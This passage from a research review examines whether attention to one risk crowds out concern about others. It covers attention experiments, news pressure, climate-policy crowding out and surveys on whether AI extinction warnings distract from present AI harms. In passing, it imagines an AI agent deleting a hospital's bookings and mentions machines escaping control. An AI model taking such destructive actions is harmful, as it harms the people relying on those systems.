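In the first experiment, 105 students watched a slideshow of ten pictures, each representing an environmental risk such as water pollution or deforestation. Every picture appeared ten times, for one second each time. The students pressed one key when a particular picture came up and a different key for all the others, so they saw each risk for the same length of time but were looking for only one. Afterwards they rated the risk they had looked for as more severe, at 4.37 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.09 for the rest. When choosing the subject of a letter to their representative in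 Congress, they picked that risk 17% of the time, compared with 9% for any given other risk.

One picture in ten might have seemed special just because the experimenters had singled it out, so the second experiment gave 85 American adults two targets in each set of four pictures. The difference in severity was almost the same as before, 4.08 against 3.78. In two further experiments, a flashing rectangle or an unrelated search for a letter drew people's eyes to one side of the screen. They tended to pick the risk shown on that side as more severe and frightening.

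In CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects*, Van Boven concluded that a risk people aren't actively attending to seems less dangerous and less worth addressing. Mrkva pointed to a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans naming climate change as the country's most important problem had fallen from 5% to 2% since December 2019. But that poll too allowed only one answer, so it doesn't show that concern fell. The experiments don't quite show this either. They compared risks that people had looked for with risks they hadn't, without measuring concern beforehand, so the whole difference could come from extra concern about the risks people had looked for.

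The effects were also small, at a little under a fifth of a standard deviation for severity. In the second experiment, the effect on fear shrank after participants spent several minutes on other questions, but the effect on severity did not clearly shrink. If brief attention to a threat adds a little concern that soon fades, attention could shift sharply during a pandemic while worry about the climate barely changed.

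All the risks in the experiments were environmental, and some were closely related, such as rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Even so, attention to one risk did not raise concern about all of them equally. A reader who spends ten minutes on an article about extinction may become more worried about AI in general, but these results suggest that her concern about extinction will increase more than her concern about passwords. Passwords would then rank lower among her concerns, even if she worries about them no less than before.

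### Storms, scandals and busy news days

Evidence from tweets and slideshows is far removed from whether anyone is held accountable. Three studies come closer because they look at what officials and reporters did when other news was heavy.

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) compares two storms in India. The first killed 250 people, American television covered it, and the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid. The second, in May 1999, killed 278. That day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre, and the networks were too occupied with the shooting to cover the storm. The storm's victims received no US government relief.

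Two storms are too few to prove anything, so Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on about 5,200 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. The networks had covered roughly a tenth of them, and the American disaster-relief office had helped in about a fifth. Comparing covered and uncovered disasters would mislead, because worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two things that change the coverage without changing the disaster. One was the Olympic Games. The other was "news pressure", the number of minutes that newscasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the forty days after the disaster. A big trial or a war raises this number, and natural disasters happen regardless of what else is in the news.

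Eisensee and Strömberg found that when the top news stories took up 2.4 more minutes, the chance that a disaster made the news fell by 4 percentage points and the chance that it received relief fell by 3. The Olympics had effects of similar size. The results held when they left out the busiest third of each year, which makes it less likely that relief fell because the big stories distracted officials themselves.

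Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For borderline disasters, which made the news only if little else was happening, the estimate was about 68 points, with a wide margin of error. This is strong evidence that lost coverage can change what a government does. But sending aid is popular and fairly cheap, and punishing a company is neither, so the effect on enforcement could be much smaller.

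Research on presidential scandals bears more directly on accountability. In *Scandal Potential*, Nyhan (2015) identified 28 scandals in the Washington Post from 1977 to 2008, dating each from the first front-page story in which a reporter or headline used the word "scandal" for a controversy about the president or the executive branch. Nyhan argues that because newsrooms have few reporters and limited space, pursuing an allegation means giving up more important coverage when there are other big stories. Politicians in the opposing party, who supply many of the allegations, also hold back if they expect nobody to notice.

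Nyhan found that heavy news made new scandals less likely. He measured this using American hurricanes, plane crashes, mass shootings, celebrity deaths and similar events, which fill the news but have nothing to do with the president's conduct. A plain comparison of busy and quiet weeks showed slightly more new scandals in the busy ones, because a scandal is itself big news and makes a week busy. In one slow week in March 1992, the estimated chance of a new scandal was 10.5%. It would have been 3.6% if a story as big as the death of Princess Diana had broken that week.

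That second figure is less precise than it looks, because it comes from a model built on 28 scandals in one newspaper. The weekly data also make it hard to distinguish a scandal that never happened from one that broke two weeks late, a difference that matters a great deal for accountability. The plain comparison pointed the other way, which is a useful warning for anyone counting AI articles. A month with many stories about both extinction and lapses may seem to show that each kind of coverage encourages the other, when a single frightening break-in produced both.

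The crowding out in both studies was accidental. In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) asked whether governments deliberately take advantage of such crowding out. They give the example of a British political adviser who wrote on 11 September 2001 that it was "a very good day" to release bad news. They tested the question using daily records of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from 2000 to 2011 and the evening news on American television.

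Competing news did reduce coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. When there had been a deadly attack that day or the day before, having four more minutes of other top stories was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points, or about a third, in the chance that the newscasts mentioned the conflict at all. Israeli forces were more likely to carry out deadly attacks the day before other stories dominated American news. This pattern appeared with predictable events, such as elections and the football World Cup, but not with natural disasters. It was also absent for targeted killings, which are hard to postpone, and for attacks with light weapons, which carry less risk to civilians. Palestinian attacks did not follow this pattern.

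The content of the broadcasts helps explain the choice of the day before. Reports on the day of an attack gave the number of dead as often as later ones did, but the next day's reports were much more likely to include funerals and interviews with relatives. Durante and Zhuravskaya concluded that Israel was trying to avoid this more emotional coverage, though they had no direct evidence of how commanders chose the dates. The pattern is still hard to explain as coincidence, since it appears only where a planner would have both the motive and the ability to choose the date.

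Companies can time their disclosures in a similar way, because managers can choose when to publish an incident report and know the date of their next product launch. There appears to be no comparable study of when AI companies disclose their failures.

### When both stories are about AI

All three studies looked at how a story competed with news on an unrelated subject, such as a flood during the Olympics. Nyhan left out wars and terrorist attacks because they might directly discourage criticism of a president, and Durante and Zhuravskaya removed every story that mentioned Israel or Palestine from their measure of competing news. These sensible choices helped isolate the effect of competition for attention, but they also mean that the studies support the critics only in a general way. A huge story about extinction can probably push a data breach out of the news, but so can an election or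 a hurricane. This effect alone is not a reason to stop warning about extinction, just as it is not a reason to stop issuing hurricane warnings.

Nyhan's news shock, which was the size of the one after Princess Diana's death, also added more than seven minutes to the top stories of a half-hour newscast, far more than most extinction warnings would. A column about superintelligence on a newspaper's inside pages takes the place of another column, but that column could just as easily have been about interest rates as about passwords.

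The little evidence on related stories suggests that covering one often makes coverage of another more likely. Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" but found that a disaster was about 7 percent more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Viewers may simply have been more interested in that type of disaster at the time, but interest in AI could rise in the same way. After a week of argument about machines escaping control, an editor may well run a story about an AI agent in a hospital's booking system that she would have turned down in a quieter month. Zhu's recession result suggests that reporters also have to make the connection. For example, an article about a rogue agent helps to expose a security lapse if it mentions the password involved.

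Nyhan has also argued the opposite. In a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump Shows How to Smother a Scandal* (2017), he argued that damaging stories about Donald Trump were arriving so fast that each displaced the last, so even bad coverage could help him by displacing worse coverage. This is the closest parallel to what the critics allege, since the competing stories were about the same man, but it was commentary and was not backed by a test. If this is right, a company that had a new security failure every week could also find that each one drew attention away from the last, even if nobody mentioned extinction risk.

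If crowding out does happen with AI, it will probably not shield companies from scrutiny over their worst failures. Nyhan accepts that some evidence is so compelling that a scandal follows whatever else is in the news, and a breach that closed a hospital for a week would surely be reported. Borderline cases, such as a test that went wrong without hurting anyone or a company that took six days to warn its customers, are more likely to be crowded out, as the borderline disasters were. These lapses are also the easiest to correct if someone asks about them in time.

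## What happens when risks or remedies are presented as rivals

Competing-risk framing presents two risks, or two remedies, as rivals for the same concern, money or effort. A critic uses it when she tells an audience to forget killer robots and worry about facial recognition, and so does a defender of catastrophic-risk framing who calls biased software trivial compared with the end of humanity. Both make the choice between risks explicit, whereas an editor who drops a story about a data breach to make room for one about extinction doesn't usually tell readers that she chose between them.

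A pollster may ask people to rank two risks, or a campaigner may offer two remedies as alternatives, such as a power to shut down dangerous models and a rule about storing passwords. Even when nobody asks people to choose, one remedy may make a problem feel handled, so that they stop supporting other remedies. The best experiments on these effects concern climate change, and most test remedies rather than risks.

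### Ranking and rating

Suppose a pollster interviews Nadia, a librarian, before and after she listens to a podcast about extinction. The pollster asks her to rate two worries from 0 to 10, and then to say which is greater.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How worried are you about data breaches at AI companies? | 6 | 7 |
| How worried are you that AI will cause human extinction? | 3 | 8 |
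| Which worries you more? | Data breaches | Extinction |

Nadia is more worried about data breaches than she was, but they are no longer her top worry. Both worries can rise together on a rating scale, but in a ranking one can move up only if the other moves down. If a thousand people answered as Nadia did, a poll with only the last question would show the share most worried about breaches falling from 100% to zero, even though every one of them had become more worried about breaches. Zhu's polls on the budget deficit and the Gulf War had the same limitation.

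Rankings are still useful for some purposes. Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) distinguish supporting a climate policy from giving it priority over other issues, and point out that governments must set priorities because budgets and time are limited. If a regulator can afford one more inspector, Nadia's ranking is relevant to where to send them. But it doesn't show whether she would accept having nobody inspect password security.

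A ranking question may also change people's concern as well as record it. A drop in the ranking alone would not show this, but a researcher could test it by having half the respondents rank the two risks before rating them, while the other half only rated them. If the people who ranked first gave data breaches lower ratings than the others did, the comparison itself would have reduced their concern.

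### A cheap remedy beside a costly one

The behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether an easy climate policy weakens support for a demanding one. The demanding policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Under the easy one, electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. This is a "nudge", a measure that steers people's choices without forbidding any.

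In the first experiment, 201 Americans read about both policies and imagined that they were policymakers. Half could either adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them adopted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55% of them adopted the tax. Everyone had read about the nudge, so knowing that it existed can't explain the difference.

Participants could support both the tax and the nudge, but some still dropped the tax, the costlier policy. This matters for the debate about AI, where the critics are usually told that society can address both kinds of risk.

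The size of the effect is uncertain. A repeat with 800 people found drops of about 8 percentage points, whether or not the description stressed the tax's cost to households, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. Another experiment used the costlier-sounding description again and found a drop of 19 points, from 45% to 26%. Some participants in that experiment were offered a nudge on a different problem, automatic enrolment of workers in a pension plan. It had no effect on support for the carbon tax, which stayed at 44%, so the participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

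Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein also varied the order of the questions. In a group of 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the carbon tax when they considered it first, compared with 59% when they considered the nudge first. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which people found less painful than the tax.

In the last experiment, telling people either of two facts about the policies removed the effect. Without those facts, support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first, a gap just short of statistical significance. Support for the tax was 72% when the description of the nudge added that it would cut emissions only slightly, and 73% when people learned that the tax revenue could pay for cuts to other taxes. Neither addition significantly changed support for the nudge. Participants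 in the earlier experiments had rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although it would do much less. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein concluded that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

### Feeling that enough has been done

People's own efforts can have a similar effect. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, a campaign in Japan asked households to save electricity by turning off lights, unplugging appliances and using less air conditioning. Seth Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) used this campaign for survey experiments with more than 14,000 participants.

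In the main survey, of about 12,000 people, half ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken. The rest either read about the campaign without a checklist or read nothing about it, as Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* explains. People who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax, and the effect was larger among those who had taken more of the actions. Checklist users also considered individual action more important relative to government action, and ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities.

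That last result comes close to the critics' first premise, because it concerns the importance of the problem as well as support for a remedy. But people rated the problem as less important after thinking about progress on it, not after hearing about a worse one. Werfel also sent the checklist to about 200 people who had first answered without it. Opposition to government action rose most among those who ticked the most boxes, according to Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can …* (2017). A checklist with one very easy action had no reliable effect, perhaps because one small act doesn't feel like enough.

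A New Zealand experiment with 1,846 smallholding owners supports Werfel's result. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that reading about the importance of individual action lowered support for climate policy in agriculture, and was less likely to lower support for wildlife protection policies. *Moderating spillover* suggests that the effect is less common than these two studies imply. It reports that reflecting on one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy, and does so only if the policy is described as costing individuals rather than industry. Werfel asked about a tax rise, which many households would expect to pay.

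### A dramatic technical fix

The closest climate parallel to AI's more ambitious safety proposals is solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. One method would spray sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Many scientists have worried that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions. Researchers call this "moral hazard", a term borrowed from insurance, where a homeowner with fire cover may take less care to prevent fires. The idea could instead serve as a "clarion call", with people concluding that the problem must be grave if experts are seriously considering dimming the sun.

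Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that support for emission cuts depended on how geoengineering was described. Americans who read that it was a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less. Describing it as a partial solution was less likely to have this effect. Describing it as disastrous also lowered support for emission cuts, by making the technology seem riskier. The first results fit the nudge experiments well, but this one doesn't, because false hope can't explain the drop. So a frightening message may sometimes weaken support for ordinary measures too.

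By contrast, *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) found a small effect in the other direction. Cherry and colleagues asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on a national carbon tax that would cost the average person about $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among people who had first read about geoengineering and 65.5% among those who hadn't. This gap could easily be chance. It became statistically significant, at 3.5 points, only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well respondents thought the tax would work.

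Respondents gave that opinion after reading about geoengineering, so the reading may have influenced it. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, object that adjusting for such answers can undo the benefit of random assignment. In their own experiment, 2,509 Americans read about geoengineering, cutting emissions, both or neither. None of the texts significantly changed average support for eight climate policies, but people who read about geoengineering became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts. The text described geoengineering's risks as well as its benefits, which probably made it look like a poor substitute for those cuts.

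All of these results come from surveys about imaginary policies, in which respondents gave up nothing by stating an opinion. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) used real money and disguised the study's purpose by including texts on abortion and gene editing. Its 2,284 American participants could earn up to 30 pence and give it to charity. Of those who read about geoengineering, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who read about ordinary ways to cut emissions and 14.8% of those who read nothing about the climate. Clicks on a climate petition and support for a carbon tax did not differ reliably either. The study was large enough to rule out a change of more than about 5 percentage points in the share who donated. This is good evidence against a large effect from a short, neutral text, though years of publicity for a working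 technology could have a different effect.

The same question arises about adaptation, meaning measures to cope with a changing climate, such as sea walls. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) showed people one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology. The versions presented it as a way to save water, reduce emissions or protect farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher political priority than those who read the other versions. A second experiment did not reproduce this result, so it is weak evidence that talk of adaptation increases concern. But neither experiment gave any sign that such talk reduces concern or support for cutting emissions.

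### "Don't be distracted"

None of these studies told people that one remedy distracts from another, as critics say extinction warnings do. Merk and Wagner came close in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*. In three experiments, they showed about 340,000 people Facebook advertisements for a large American environmental charity.

In the first experiment, the advertisements included a request to "like" the charity's page. Those that called geoengineering part of a rational or sensible climate policy had about the same effect as similar ones about clean technology. The next two experiments compared a plain appeal to cut emissions with several longer ones. One included an explanation that geoengineering would limit warming without addressing its cause, followed by the line "Don't be distracted by solar geoengineering."

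Among liberals, 2.06% of those who saw the plain appeal signed up for the charity's newsletter, compared with 0.89% of those who saw the warning about distraction, a drop of more than half. Among moderates, the rate fell from 1.34% to 0.86%. Losing that many liberal sign-ups would make the warning a poor way for a charity to recruit supporters.

However, the warning did not reduce "likes" for the charity's page, and among moderates it raised them from 2.55% to 3.56%. An advertisement that promoted geoengineering as a way to avoid emission cuts also reduced newsletter sign-ups, so the talk of distraction can't fully explain the drop. The extra text or the unfamiliar technology may have put people off. Merk and Wagner caution against reading much into the differences between wordings. A click on Facebook is also a poor measure of what someone thinks a government should do.

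The messenger may matter more than the wording. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) gave 2,123 American voters messages that described geoengineering as a complement to emission cuts, a substitute for them or a moral hazard. Support for geoengineering depended much more on whether the source belonged to the voter's own political side than on which description the source used.

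### Are present and future AI risks natural rivals?

In these experiments, people tended to abandon a remedy when another seemed to achieve most of the same result at less cost to them. Because the pension nudge addressed a different problem, it did not weaken support for the carbon tax. The green nudge stopped weakening that support once people learned how little the nudge would achieve. A balanced account of geoengineering that included its risks usually had no effect. The role of cost is less certain than the role of perceived effectiveness, because stressing the carbon tax's price lowered support for it without increasing the green nudge's effect.

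The following points about AI are inferred from climate research, not from studies of AI. An extinction warning alone meets few of these conditions. It describes a danger without offering relief, so it gives people little reason to feel that anyone has dealt with data breaches.

A promise to prevent catastrophe is more likely than a warning about one to crowd out other measures. Suppose the company whose agent deleted the hospital's bookings announces a council of eminent scientists to guard against loss of control. Like the green nudge, the council costs the public nothing, appears to address the same problem and is easy to overrate. Some readers may conclude that the company is taking AI safety seriously and stop asking about the password in the test folder. The effect on the public may be modest, though. *Moderating spillover* found crowding out only when individuals would bear the cost,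 and a rule about passwords would cost the company money but most readers nothing.

The evidence also bears on whether the two sides of the AI debate create the trade-off themselves. *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday, and the signers of the 2023 statement asked for extinction to be a global "priority". Both calls invite people to rank the risks. If a pollster or a politician then asks people to choose, one risk has to rank lower, even among people who have become more worried about both. Being told to choose could also lead people to associate each risk with a rival camp. If Nadia admires a scientist who warns of extinction, and a campaigner against data breaches calls that scientist a crank, she may discount what the campaigner says about breaches. This is plausible because partisan sources mattered in Magistro and colleagues' experiment, but AI risks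 may not divide people as American party politics does.

The scarcity is real, however, and if the two sides refuse to discuss priorities, whoever sets a committee's agenda will choose for them. The criticism is fairer when lawmakers can adopt both remedies. A state senator could vote on the same afternoon for a bill requiring companies to report security breaches within three days and another requiring them to test new models for catastrophic dangers. If supporters of each bill tell her that the other is a distraction, she may vote for only one and consider AI dealt with.

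*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021), a review of household action and support for climate policy, recommends presenting small steps as part of a larger goal. The nudge experiments suggest also stating plainly what each step leaves undone. For example, supporters of the testing bill could say that it would not have removed the live password from the hospital's test folder. Support for the nudge did not fall significantly when people learned how little it would do, so this admission might not lose the bill many votes.

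## Do warnings of AI extinction lower concern about present AI harms?

Studies of pandemics and carbon taxes are only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings about AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis directly, in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about extinction made participants think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently change their views of present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. This is the best evidence so far against the critics' first premise, although one result supports that premise. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask participants who should be held accountable for a particular failure.

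### Three experiments in 2024

Hoes and Gilardi registered their 69 hypotheses for the three studies in advance, which makes it harder to present a pattern found afterwards as a prediction. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

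Each study compared four groups. One read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they answered only the capability question, which was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" an outcome. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be mixing likelihood with impact when they answered it, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (how likely the outcome was within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). Study 3 included all three questions.

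The table shows how far above or below the control group's average rating the average was for people who read about extinction. A dash means the question was not part of the study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
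| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The correction is needed because Study 2 alone had 27 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% level, about one test in twenty is significant by chance when there is no real effect.

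Six of the seven results about immediate risks are positive, including the only one that survived the correction. In Study 1, the headlines about extinction raised the rating for immediate risks almost two-thirds as much as they raised the rating for existential risks. If anything, this looks like affect generalization, in which worry about one danger increases worry about another.

Even after reading about extinction, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms could end humanity. The scale stopped at 10, which may have left too little room to rate extinction far above mass unemployment.

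### The fall in rated impact

The largest effect in the table, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, is what critics of extinction talk would have predicted. Writers in BMJ argued that privacy hazards look trivial beside human annihilation. Someone who thinks this way may see present harms as less important without seeing them as less likely. In Study 2, people who read about extinction rated immediate risks as less significant than the control group did, but more likely.

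The uncorrected p-value for this fall was below 0.005, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 200 tries. The correction raised it to 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. A result at 0.051 is practically as strong as one at 0.049, so missing the cut-off is not a good reason to dismiss the fall.

Better grounds for doubt come from Study 3, which asked the same question of more people and found a rise of 0.11, with a p-value of 0.45. These two numbers are enough to work out roughly how precise the estimate is. A p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is about 0.146. The approximate 95% interval is then:

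0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = −0.18 to +0.40

The interval contains the average effects that fit the data reasonably well, and a fall of 0.42 is far outside it. For its participants and headlines, Study 3 therefore rules out an average fall of more than about 0.18 points, or 2% of the scale's range.

Study 3 doesn't rule out a smaller fall in concern. The average would drop by 0.18 if 18 in every hundred readers lowered their rating by one point, or if six in every hundred lowered it by three points, and nobody else changed. To show that there is no effect, a researcher has to decide which effects would be too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that range. Study 3 is reassuring if only a fall of at least half a point would matter. An experiment would need roughly eight times as many people to rule out a fall of a tenth of a point.

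The two studies' results also differ by 0.53 points. The same arithmetic applied to Study 2 suggests that chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred pairs of studies. An average that gives more weight to the more precise study shows a fall of between 0.15 and 0.2 points, with an interval that only just includes zero. This average means little, however, if the studies measured different things.

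Warnings of AI extinction may have lowered concern about present harms. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while all of those in Study 3 were American. Participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, but those in Study 3 rated all the statements. The control group in Study 3 therefore read no headlines about catastrophe but still rated a list of possible catastrophes. If comparison with extinction makes bias seem less important, it may have done so in the control group too, and the experiment would have understated the effect. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers can check whether the fall in concern in Study 2 came mainly from the British participants.

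The headlines also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential risks by only 0.31 points on the ten-point scale in Study 3, and this rise was no longer statistically significant after the correction. If each extra point of belief in catastrophe took half a point off the rated impact of present harms, which would be a severe trade-off, five headlines would lower the impact rating by only about 0.16 points. Study 3 could not have distinguished that from no effect. People whose fear of extinction grew by several points over a few years might change their views of other risks much more.

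The claim in Hoes and Gilardi's title that warnings of extinction "do not distract" is therefore stronger than their results. They are more careful in the article, where they report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That is a fair reading, and enough to answer critics who treat distraction as inevitable.

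### What the experiments left out

None of the three questions asked people how worried they were. Someone can think that misinformation is likely and serious without worrying about it much, and the British survey on climate change during the pandemic had the same gap. The immediate risks were also not operational lapses. People have been hearing about bias and job losses for years, and extinction warnings might more easily distract them from an unfamiliar failure, such as a live password in a test folder.

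Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, but not blame for an incident or demands for an investigation. The closest were support for a petition on responsible AI development, willingness to sign one, and support for AI policies. The main article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact. Willingness to sign matters because a reader might consider bias as serious as before but be less inclined to act on it. However, people can sign a petition for responsible development without naming a company or asking it to explain anything.

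The experiments also tested the effect of warnings in a single sitting, whereas people hear about extinction repeatedly and sometimes at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a much longer exposure. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 and then took objections and questions for about 45 minutes. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points.

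The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and there was no comparison group. Still, the result suggests that an hour of argument can change newcomers' minds considerably, although 61% of the audience gave the same answer as before. The survey did not ask about present harms. Adding two or three questions about data breaches or biased software at the next such event would provide a rough test of the distraction hypothesis with a stronger exposure to extinction warnings.

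Most people also have no say in which AI failures get investigated. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of why people attribute human qualities to AI, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) take Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence that talk of existential risk does not distract individuals from present harms, but leave open whether it affects institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, or regulators' attention. For example, a newspaper editor may think data breaches are as serious as ever and still assign the only technology reporter to a story about extinction.

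In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions on AI undermine its governance. They published it five months after Hoes and Gilardi's article. Hoes and Gilardi's survey of the public can't refute this argument, but it weakens any version that relies on voters losing interest in present harms.

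Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, admitted in response to Hoes and Gilardi's article that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He thought that neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy had been distracted. He also thought that campaigners on catastrophic risks and campaigners on present harms have often helped each other, despite being reluctant to cooperate. His view of the coalitions is an informed observer's judgement about institutions, which the experiments did not study.

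### Which warnings people find compelling

If warnings of extinction are gripping enough to displace concern about present harms, they should do well when compared directly with messages about those harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, ran such a comparison with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

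Each participant answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scores zero. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate them all highly.

Messages about jobs performed best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk performed worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons, including people's reluctance to think about death and having nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. The message test did not examine these explanations.

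These results are some evidence that people can still attend to other concerns after hearing about extinction. Participants could see an extinction message on the same screen as one about jobs, and they tended to find the jobs message more compelling. But the method ranks themes, so one had to come last even if every message would have moved people to act. It also can't show whether seeing an extinction message made anyone care less about jobs, because that would require a comparison with people who never saw an extinction message.

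Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. The mental-health theme would have averaged about zero without one very unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The contest shows that messages about some present harms beat messages about extinction, but it doesn't show that messages about operational lapses would, because no theme covered security failures, ignored alerts or late disclosure.

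Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations, and they accept that AI could cause extinction. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this would build support for rules that reduce catastrophic risk as well. The critics give similar practical advice for almost the opposite reason. They fear that extinction talk captures the public's attention, while Trippenbach and colleagues think it doesn't hold people's attention.

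Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the international summit that followed it. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led his family to sue OpenAI. A death linked to a named company's product seems to have raised interest in regulation more than two years of extinction warnings had. However, search data don't measure how much space those warnings took up in newspapers or committee hearings.

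### Signs of displacement in 2023

Before anyone had published an experiment, the best available evidence was what happened after extinction warnings became prominent in spring 2023. An analysis posted online late that year examined government policy, internet searches, social-media followers, charitable funding and parallels from environmentalism. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who warn of extinction than to their critics.

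President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered issues including bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The main sign that extinction risk was displacing present harms in policy was the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better placed to handle present harms.

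Work on present harms also continued to receive funding. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Several prominent critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster during the period of heavy extinction coverage than before it.

A slightly more formal test of the search data estimated how searches related to existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, people and organisations, after adjusting for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and those for Emily Bender by 0.4. The other ten estimates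 were indistinguishable from zero.

This test assumed that nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search. That is hard to believe, because people like Bender were in the news partly for disputing the warnings. A reader who searches for her after such a dispute is interested in an argument about AI, and perhaps not in wrongful arrests. The fall in searches for "copyright" is also hard to interpret, because many of them have nothing to do with AI.

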